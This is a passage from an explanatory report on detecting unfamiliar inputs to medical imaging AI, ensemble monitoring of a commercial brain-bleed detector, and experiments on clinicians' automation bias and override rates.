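The researchers also edited additions such as rulers and annotations out of 478 images and ran the models again. Some diagnoses had been right only because of the ruler or annotation. Counting correct answers would make such a diagnosis look reliable, although the model might fail on the next patient if the ruler were missing. This is an argument for flagging unfamiliar inputs even when the model is right.

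Removing the images with poor Mahalanobis scores left fewer images with rulers or annotations, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend first using the Mahalanobis score to set aside unfamiliar images, then using a second score to set aside those with uncertain predictions. This made the remaining diagnoses more reliable but left more cases to the clinician.

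Li and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from a different source. A model's features can reveal only differences that were useful for its training task. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.54, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. A model trained to tell moles from melanomas might likewise lack the features needed to recognise that a rash is neither.

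Low confidence can also come from a familiar but ambiguous case, such as a lesion on which experts disagree. The clinician may want to know about such a case, but a warning that the image is unlike the training data would give the wrong reason. The reason matters because a second opinion could help with an ambiguous mole, while a scan of the wrong part of the body needs to go to different software.

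Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the score can fix this, and neither can larger models or more data. Their argument is a convincing reason not to expect one detector to catch every mismatch, but a weaker reason to avoid detectors altogether, because a hospital can often name the failures it most wants to catch.

### Training a detector on known failures

A developer who knows the likely failures can train a detector on examples of them. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, tested two such detectors for software that reads photographs of the retina. One used 39 simple measurements, such as how round the image is and whether its corners are dark, and the other was a neural network. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 for separating ordinary retinal photographs from chest X-rays, skin photographs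 and other kinds of image. The simpler detector took as little as 31 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 183 for the network.

A hospital therefore may not need an elaborate method to reject the wrong kind of image. The external test may have been easier than it sounds, since the study lists two of the same collections in both its training and external data. Such a detector would also accept a round retinal photograph from a new camera, even though a change of machine misled the Moorfields system.

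*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports 99% accuracy at separating 50 brain scans from 50 unrelated images, but it has not yet tested harder cases such as brain CT or damaged MRI scans.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan worked on the harder problem of other chest diseases. Their method, RF-Deep, works with a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. It extracts the model's features from regions around the outlined tumours and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained the forest on scans labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, and 20 of each were enough for good results. The table shows the share of unfamiliar scans caught when 95% of familiar ones pass, using the version recommended when the kind of mismatch is not known in advance.

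| Unfamiliar CT scans | RF-Deep | Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs | 80% | 55% | 62% |
| Chest scans of patients without COVID-19 | 67% | 42% | 51% |
| Kidney cancer | 100% | 97% | 77% |
| COVID-19 (no examples in training) | 74% | 4% | 64% |
| Breast cancer (no examples in training) | 90% | 90% | 65% |

The last two rows are the most encouraging because they suggest that a detector trained on a few known failures can also catch related ones. On the COVID-19 scans, the Mahalanobis detector did no better than random flagging. But when the model had outlined a small region, under about 4.3 cubic centimetres, RF-Deep missed between 54% and 69% of the scans in the four chest groups.

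Unlike most detectors, RF-Deep was also designed not to flag every change of scanner, because the tumour model was about equally accurate on scans from different manufacturers. A hospital using Mia would want that flag, so a detector that suits one model can be useless for another, even if both receive the same scans.

### Comparing with the original training data

Most detectors keep only a summary of the training data, because the developer cannot send the patients' images to every hospital. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares a new scan with the training images without moving either. It trains a small classifier to tell the scan apart from all the training images and measures how long that takes. The classifier learns to separate a scan with an unusual feature faster than a typical one.

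The process has four steps:

1. The developer sends the hospital a copy of the classifier, which starts with features from the diagnostic model.
2. The hospital trains its copy on the new scan, and the developer trains another copy on the original images.
3. The hospital returns its copy, and the developer averages the two, giving a weight of 0.8 to its own and 0.2 to the hospital's.
4. They repeat the exchange until the classifier separates the scan from the training images. Few rounds mean that the scan is unfamiliar.

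In tests with pacemakers, rulers and written annotations, this method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative and 0.60 for softmax. On the tumour-cell images from OpenMIBOOD, its AUROC was 0.98 for far inputs but only 0.69 for near ones. The comparison did not include the many-layer Mahalanobis method that had performed best in OpenMIBOOD.

Each scan took between 40 seconds and four minutes, which might be acceptable for a routine skin referral but less so for an emergency head scan. The hospital would also need the developer to keep the training data and a working connection for as long as the model is in use.

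### Learning from clinicians' answers

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, propose asking clinicians about a few cases and using the answers to improve later flags. Their system works with an existing detector and can request a review of at most 5% of cases. It chooses cases near the current boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, with a preference for those just on the familiar side, where a missed mismatch would be most harmful. The clinician gives a diagnosis or says whether the case is within the model's intended use. The system stores the image's features with that answer and adjusts the score of each later image:

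new score = *s* + *β*(*δ* + *H*)

Here *s* is the original score, with higher values meaning more familiar. *δ* is the image's greatest similarity to a confirmed familiar case minus its greatest similarity to a confirmed unfamiliar one. *H* is an extra term of +1 or −1 that applies only when the image closely resembles a stored case, and *β* sets the strength of the correction. The method does not change the diagnostic model, so it may be easier to introduce in a hospital than one that retrains the model.

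Across four sets of skin and tissue images, the average share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar at the usual threshold fell from 72.63% to 60.26%. The improvement varied widely: the share fell from 51% to 22% on one set of bowel-tissue images, but only from 78% to 77% on a set of breast-tissue images. When the system chose cases for review at random, the average was 62.52%, so using the answers from the review mattered much more than how the cases were selected.

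Ye and colleagues tested their system with the datasets' correct labels in place of real clinicians' answers, which probably makes the results too optimistic. The dermatologists in Combalia's study usually failed to recognise conditions absent from the models' training data. If a clinician mistook such a condition for a familiar one, the system would store the mistake and become less likely to flag the next similar patient.

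### When nobody outside the company knows the training data

All these methods assume that someone can identify the data a model learned from, which is often impossible for large general-purpose models. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that such models learn in several stages, each with different data. A model may learn first from a vast collection of text and images, then from examples of instructions and answers, then from people's preferences among its answers, and sometimes from data for a particular task. A chest X-ray could resemble data from the first stage but nothing from the later ones.

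The paper proposes calling an input out-of-distribution if it is unfamiliar at any stage that matters for the task. The definition is sensible, but nobody outside the company can apply it if the company does not disclose the data. Methods such as the Mahalanobis distance also need the model's internal features, which a hospital using a commercial model over the internet usually cannot get.

Because the training data of closed models are secret, *OODBench* (2026) starts with models whose training data are public. It estimates that for at least 90% of these models, no more than 5% of its unusual test images overlap with the training data. It infers that similar images will also be unfamiliar to closed models, and tests them on those. This inference is plausible for everyday photographs but riskier for medicine, where a company may have bought or licensed hospital data that no open model has.

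Conversely, a supposedly unfamiliar test image may have been in the training data. Anthony and colleagues left large pretrained models out of their comparison for this reason, since those models were probably trained on the public skin and X-ray collections. A good result on a public collection might show only that the model had seen those images before.

Even very large models need a check for unfamiliar inputs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that extremely large models remain limited by their training data. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025), four existing detectors built on a model trained with images and text had average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.79 for unfamiliar diseases, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for four detectors that used images alone. The researchers' own method,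 which examines lesions at several magnifications, did better than both groups, so a large pretrained model can help if developers adapt it to the task.

Hospitals may find it more useful to compare a new patient with the patients on whom a model was tested than with its training data. GPT-5.2, for example, was tested on 460 biopsied skin lesions. Clinicians cannot tell whether a new patient's rash resembles OpenAI's training data, but they can see that it is unlike the tested lesions, so the test's accuracy figures do not apply to it. A hospital could automate this comparison by using another network's features to measure how much each new case differs from the tested ones. This measure would not show which differences affect GPT-5.2's answers, so the hospital would still need evidence from the answers themselves, such as whether other models agree with them.

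## Checking a commercial brain-bleed detector with five other models

Comparing a product's output with other models' answers requires only the scan and the output, whereas most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors need the model's internal features or training data. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* that users of commercial radiology tools get only a probability, or sometimes just a yes or no. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) report in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* that most customers cannot measure a product's accuracy themselves and rely on the vendor to do it.

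A hospital can check a product's past results against radiologists' written reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), several language models read reports from 14 hospitals and voted on whether each described a brain bleed. This kind of check comes too late to help the patients whose scans are reviewed. The radiologists could also see the product's output when they dictated, so a report could repeat the product's mistake and make it look correct.

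In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University describe the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), a check they designed to run while the radiologist is reading the scan. It consists of five models that look for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The group used it to monitor a commercial detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose maker has not disclosed its design or training data.

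### From five answers to a flag

The five models are two ResNets and three DenseNets, both common types of neural network. Each had already been trained to recognise everyday photographs before the researchers trained it separately on 18,370 head scans from a 2019 public competition. About 41% of the scans showed a bleed.

Each model classifies a new scan as showing a brain bleed or not. The system counts how many of the five results match the product's output and uses that count to sort the case into one of three categories. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) suggest an action for each category in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*.

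| | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reports a bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| Product reports no bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |
| Suggested action | Proceed | Take a closer look | Seek a second opinion |

Under the preprint's advice for decreased confidence, the radiologist may disregard the output and read the scan in the usual way, which is closer to an override. The researchers chose the thresholds with advice from radiologists, after measuring the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. Lowering confidence takes much more disagreement when the output is negative. If the product reports no bleed and four of the five models detect one, the case still counts as "similar confidence".

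### Results on 2,919 scans

The test scans came from Stanford, and 45% of them showed a bleed.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Errors were about four times as common when at least one model disagreed with the product, so agreement is some evidence that the product is right. But all five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, so the check missed 23% of them. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes these missed errors as 4% of cases. That figure makes the check look better at catching errors than it was, because it is a share of all scans, most of which had no error to catch.

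The preprint also breaks down the counts by what the product reported. These counts imply that the product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds (40%) and wrongly reported a bleed on 60 of the 1,604 other scans (4%). The product was wrong in 3% of cases when all five models agreed that there was a bleed, and in 12% when all five agreed that there was none. Full agreement was therefore more reassuring when the product reported a bleed than when it reported a clear scan.

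These counts come from the May 2025 preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study that October, and the results quoted from the published version are consistent with the preprint. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey reports a largest accuracy gain of 38.57%, compared with 38% in the preprint. Carey's figures for the accuracy of negative outputs at the two lower rates of bleeding match the preprint's.

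### Where bleeds are common and where they are rare

Bleeds appeared on 45% of the test scans, a higher share than most departments see, so Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to bring the share down to 30%, 15% or 5%. To calculate how much accuracy would rise, they assumed that a radiologist would correct every error among the cases with decreased confidence. They counted a flag as a false alarm if the product had been right. The last two columns of the table convert their percentages into approximate numbers of scans, using the counts above.

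| Scans with a bleed | Flagged output | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

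The two published percentages are hard to compare because they seem to have different denominators. The gain is relative to the accuracy of positive or negative outputs alone. If 5% of scans show a bleed, for example, about 46% of the product's positive outputs are correct, and fixing the flagged errors raises this to about 63%, a 38% gain. The false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans, since for positive outputs it falls almost in proportion to the number of bleeds. A gain of 4.7% with a false-alarm rate of 0.89% corresponds to roughly one false alarm for every error caught, a smaller benefit than the percentages suggest.

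When bleeds are rare, the product misses fewer of them and raises more false alarms. This leaves fewer errors for flags to catch among negative outputs and slightly more among positive ones. At 5% prevalence, about nine in ten flagged reports of a bleed are false, compared with about half at 30%. A flag is therefore a much stronger reason to reject a reported bleed where bleeds are rare.

For negative outputs, Fang and colleagues found a net benefit only at 30%. At 15% the gain and the false alarms were about equal, and at 5% the false alarms outweighed the gain. However, that comparison weights a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look about equally. At 5%, the radiologist would find one missed bleed for every four or five flagged scans, so following the flags would still be worthwhile if missing a bleed is ten times as bad as an unnecessary second look.

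A larger problem is that, judging from the published gains, the rule for negative outputs flags only about 100 of the 532 missed bleeds. Flagging every negative output that at least one model disagreed with would catch 415. But where 5% of scans show a bleed, that would find 16 missed bleeds and cause about 410 false alarms per 1,000 scans, and radiologists would probably stop paying attention to the flags.

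Hospitals also need to know which row of the table applies to them. In the preprint's figures from late 2024, Stanford found bleeds on 35% of in-patients' scans, 9% of out-patients' scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. An emergency department using the study's thresholds should therefore expect results closer to the 5% rows. These figures contradict Carey, which links the 30% rate to emergency departments, and Stanford Medicine, which also says the benefit for negative outputs is in emergency departments.

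Resampling changes how many bleeds there are, but not what they look like. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* tested another commercial detector, from Aidoc, at a trauma centre. That detector caught 90% of bleeds in in-patients, 82% in emergency patients and 7 of 13 in out-patients. If out-patients' bleeds are harder to see, an out-patient clinic would have more missed bleeds than the 5% rows show, and the five models may miss them too. A hospital would have to set its thresholds using its own scans.

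### When all the models have the same gap

All five models missed 22% of the bleeds that the product had missed (117 of 532). If the models made mistakes independently and each missed half of these bleeds, all five would miss only about 3% of them (0.5⁵). So either each model missed about three-quarters of these bleeds or, more plausibly, the models tended to miss the same ones.

The five models learned from the same collection of scans, so any gap in it affects all five. If that collection and the product's training data both contained almost no children, all six models might miss the same bleed in a child, and the radiologist would see "increased confidence". This would be worse than no check, because it would add false support to the error. Nobody outside the company can say how likely a shared gap is. The competition's licence allows only non-commercial use, but Fang and colleagues do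 not know whether the company trained its product on the same scans.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how much such overlap reduces the value of extra models. For *M* models whose failures have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent models is

*M* / [1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*]

Five models are equivalent to five independent models if the correlation between them is 0, about 1.7 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. Choi and colleagues studied models that outline structures such as polyps and tumours, and counted an outline as a failure if it was in roughly the worst third. Groups of four different models were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent models on average, depending on the task. Models from the same family also tended to perform more alike on the same images than models from different families. Bleed detection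 may not follow the same pattern, but the five Stanford models come from only two families.

Products from different companies can also make the same errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven general-purpose AI systems on difficult real cases. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases a majority chose the same wrong answer. It concludes that when systems share errors like this, asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion". The cases were unusual, so the systems could share fewer errors on routine scans.

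Unfortunately, models' successes and failures may coincide most on the cases where clinicians also need help. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) analysed two models' answers on Daneshjou's skin images. The models were right together or wrong together more often than expected by chance on lesions that two dermatologists had both misjudged, but not on lesions that both had judged correctly.

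Training the five models on different collections of scans would probably reduce the overlap. Fang and colleagues suggest adding artificial scans with small bleeds, unusual patients or image faults. Both remedies address only the gaps that someone has thought of.

### Hard scans and unfamiliar scans

Disagreement among the models is also a poor guide to why the product might be wrong. The researchers labelled 281 scans in detail and calculated which features were associated with full agreement. Among scans with a bleed, the size of the bleed was by far the most important feature. Among scans without one, the leading features were brain volume, the patient's age and head rotation. Calcium deposits and tumours, which can look like blood, reduced agreement. The analysis also included the make of scanner and several of its settings, but none of these was among the leading features.

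Most disagreement therefore seems to occur on scans that are hard for any reader, including scans like those the models were trained on. This matters little to a radiologist deciding about one patient, because a small bleed is as good a reason to look again as an unfamiliar scanner. It matters more to a hospital deciding whether to suspend the product, because the hospital would need to know whether its scans had changed.

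Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement between the product and the five models over weeks or months to detect distribution shift, but they did not test this. A fall in agreement could mean that a new scanner had made the product less accurate, or that it had made the five models less accurate while the product worked as before. The monitoring system can also fail on unfamiliar patients. Its developers found that its performance differed by gender, age and race, and they suspect that gaps or mismatches in the training data are the cause.

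The same laboratory has worked on two other checks for closed products. In one, Le and colleagues run the product again on 18 altered copies of a scan, such as rotated, blurred or noisy versions, and combine the answers into a new probability. For bleeds, this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 5.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The method needs probabilities from the product and a set of labelled scans. Le and colleagues tested it only on their own models, as stand-ins for commercial ones. If a product has never learned to recognise a kind of bleed, it may give the same wrong answer for every altered copy.

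The other check applies the distance idea from out-of-distribution detectors without needing access to the product's internals. In *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, Carey describes how the laboratory trained a separate model on its own scans and reports, then measured how far each new scan's features lay from those of scans the product had correctly cleared. Adding this check to the product raised the share of bleeds caught from 64% to between 75% and 81%, with a moderate increase in false positives.

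### Commercial detectors in routine use

A monitoring system is more useful if the product it monitors often fails, and recent tests in ordinary hospital patients suggest that many products are less accurate than published. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found an average sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) tested one product on 48,208 scans at Emory University. The product detected 81.5% of bleeds, compared with 93.6% in the evidence for its FDA clearance. It detected 86.8% of fresh bleeds but only 66.8% of old ones.

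A distribution shift could explain this pattern. In a company blog post, *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, Willemink (2026) suggests that the product was trained mainly on emergency patients with fresh, obvious bleeds. Willemink notes that nobody can verify this because the company has not published its training data.

*Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested an older version of another product, RAPID ICH, on 844 emergency scans at a Danish hospital. The tool caught 55 of 63 bleeds but also reported bleeding on 203 scans that had none, so only 21% of its positive results were correct. Almost two-thirds of the false positives were caused by two harmless findings, thickening of the membrane around the brain and calcium deposits in the tissue that produces brain fluid. A radiologist who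 recognises one of these at the spot the tool marked has a more specific reason to override it than an agreement score can give.

*Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested four products on the same 436 emergency scans in Seoul. Their sensitivity ranged from 85% to 92%. Each missed 17% to 35% of small bleeds and none of the large ones. The products may have missed bleeds in different patients, but a hospital that buys a second product to check the first should expect the least help with small bleeds.

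### A calculated benefit

No radiologist used the EMM's warnings in the Stanford study. The gains in accuracy depend on the assumption that a radiologist who looks at a flagged scan is always right. In the Danish study, a first-year trainee reading without AI did better than the product but still missed 3 of 63 bleeds and reported 72 that were not there.

The calculation also uses the product working alone as its baseline, but a radiologist normally reads every scan and would find many of the missed bleeds without a flag. Willemink cites a study of 9,954 scans at the University of Alabama in which radiologists were 99.5% accurate without an AI detector and 99.2% accurate with one. If most radiologists are that accurate, a warning can prevent few errors. Its main use might be to help them dismiss false reports of bleeding more quickly.

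The study also left out harm from false reassurance. A radiologist who sees "increased confidence" on a scan reported as clear may look at it less carefully, and 117 such scans in the test contained a bleed. Only experiments with radiologists can measure whether the message has this effect.

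## Whether clinicians catch a faulty model without a warning

The Stanford calculation assumed that a radiologist who looks at a flagged scan always corrects the error. Most products have no monitor to flag errors, so a hospital with an unnoticed distribution shift depends on its clinicians to spot wrong outputs unprompted. Several research groups have tested whether clinicians can do this by showing them wrong outputs without warning. In most of these experiments, the clinicians' accuracy fell sharply, even when the researchers had expected the model's fault to be obvious.

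### A deliberately biased model

In December 2023, *JAMA* published an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

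The first two vignettes had no AI input and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's rating for each disease, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six used a standard model, and three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that attributed heart failure to overweight patients.

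About half of the clinicians (226) also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the rating. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density or body fat. A clinician who noticed that the heatmap for pneumonia highlighted bone would have had a good reason to override the model.

| Diagnostic accuracy | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
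|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 73% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered about two percentage points of the loss, a gain that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the model.

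One possible reason is that the participants treat patients and are not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. Another is that the heatmaps didn't make the diagnosis easier. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the advice less work than accepting it. A heatmap that highlights the bones is a reason to distrust the rating, but the clinician must still work out whether the lungs show pneumonia.

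The clinicians also had little chance to find the pattern from three biased cases. A high pneumonia score for one 85-year-old is not suspicious. Someone would have to compare many cases, as with Mia's recalls after the scanner upgrade, to see that many old patients without pneumonia were also getting high scores.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If a fault like this affected fewer than about one patient in five, clinicians without heatmaps would still be more accurate on average with the model than without it. A hospital that checked only average accuracy could therefore conclude that the model was helping, while the affected patients received worse diagnoses. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar loss in an experiment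 on withholding predictions, where wrong predictions reduced treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%.

### Explanations that speed up agreement

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 experiment in the journal *Radiology* that compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the suspicious area. Others saw a global explanation, which compared the X-ray with a typical image of the suggested diagnosis.

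When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference too small to interpret. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when the explanations were local, whether or not the advice was right. A box makes it easy to check one spot, which helps if the disease is there, but it may draw attention away from disease elsewhere.

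### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The 27 participants assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps determine the next step in a woman's care. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

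The 11 least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among 11 moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the five most experienced.

These drops in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the help from right ones. Dratsch and colleagues report no results for radiologists reading without suggestions. If the least experienced group would have been right half the time unaided, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. The chest X-ray experiment has the same limitation.

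*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also measured unaided accuracy, and used a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with the AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six.

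The readers dealt better with false alarms. The AI had wrongly marked 14 other mammograms, all from women without cancer, as suspicious, and median specificity on these rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of them. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI, whose prompts there had scores of 10% and 35%. Such low scores may have reassured the readers.

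Readers may have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women in the second round partly because they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. Eye-tracking data provide some evidence that the AI reduced their searching. On the cancers the AI had missed, their gaze paused 0.44 times a second with it and 0.47 times without it. The difference is small compared with the loss in sensitivity, so some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it.

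A shift can also lower a model's scores, for example if a scanner upgrade has the opposite effect to the one in Grampian. Readers would then see fewer prompts on cancers, and Taib's experiment suggests that they would not fully make up for the missing prompts.

Experience may protect better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), readers judged brain scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so the difference between the groups is only suggestive.

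### Two errors behind one override rate

A clinician can follow a model that is wrong or reject one that is right. Clinicians in the experiments above often made the first error, but a hospital also loses accuracy through the second. An override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians set aside, mixes correct overrides with mistaken ones:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override, and *f* is the share of right outputs that they override. A hospital usually knows only the total, and many combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* produce the same total. The table gives an invented example for 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

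| | Usual month | The model gets worse | Clinicians lose confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 30 | 120 | 30 |
| Right outputs overridden | 19 | 16 | 106 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Final errors | 39 | 96 | 126 |

The override rate nearly triples in both of the last two columns, but clinicians are catching most of the errors from a distribution shift in only one of them. In the other, the model is unchanged, and clinicians would make fewer errors by accepting every output. A steady rate does not prove that the model is safe either, since the model may have worsened without anyone noticing.

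Measuring agreement has the same weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept all of an accurate system's advice may perform well even if they can't tell when it is wrong. After a distribution shift, their accuracy would fall with the system's.

Researchers can separate the two errors by recording the clinician's first answer, the model's advice and the final answer, then comparing all three with the truth. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures of this kind:

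- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the model's answer, among those where the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the clinician keeps the first answer, among those where the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those final diagnoses were correct. These counts imply that relative AI reliance was at least 84% and relative self-reliance was about 70%. The clinicians gained far more than they lost by listening to the AI, but they still gave up about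 three in ten of the correct diagnoses that it contradicted.

### Who was right in disagreements

Studies with known diagnoses differ widely on who tends to be right when clinicians and a model disagree. The table adds two studies to the one on ear disease. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) compared readers of different seniority in Singapore. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bones.

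| Disagreements with the AI | Number | Clinicians right |
|---|---|---|
| Ear disease: clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis | 104 | 32% |
| Mammograms: junior residents | 838 | 33% |
| Mammograms: senior residents | 380 | 37% |
| Mammograms: consultants | 319 | 45% |
| Brittle bones: at least five of seven radiologists | 86 | 88% |

On the mammograms where they disagreed with the AI, even the consultants would have done slightly better if they had always deferred to it. For the children with brittle bones, deferring would have been a serious mistake, because the AI was usually wrong in the disputed cases and most of its errors were missed fractures. This fits the expectation that overriding is more useful for unusual patients. But the last row includes only cases in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and a majority is more reliable than one reader.

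Some researchers think clinicians reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *Co-Defining Transparency* cites controlled studies in which this disuse was the more common and more consequential failure. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a condition of the esophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions.

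This is compatible with strong automation bias, because a good model gives clinicians many more chances to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician rejects 10% of its right outputs and follows 60% of its wrong ones. The clinician then rejects 90 right outputs and follows 60 wrong ones. If a distribution shift raises the model's errors to 300 and the clinician's habits stay the same, the clinician rejects 70 right outputs and follows 180 wrong ones. Advice to trust the model more could therefore become harmful after the shift, even if it was sensible before.

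### Override rates in hospitals

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) has the largest set of field data. It covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, signed by 389 radiologists in one hospital system whose sites introduced an AI detector between August 2019 and July 2022. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the detector's positive alerts. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilised. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans that the detector had cleared.

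The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the alerts were, or that they stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may have agreed with the alerts partly because they feared liability for a missed clot. The data can't show which explanation is right, because no independent panel established which patients had clots.

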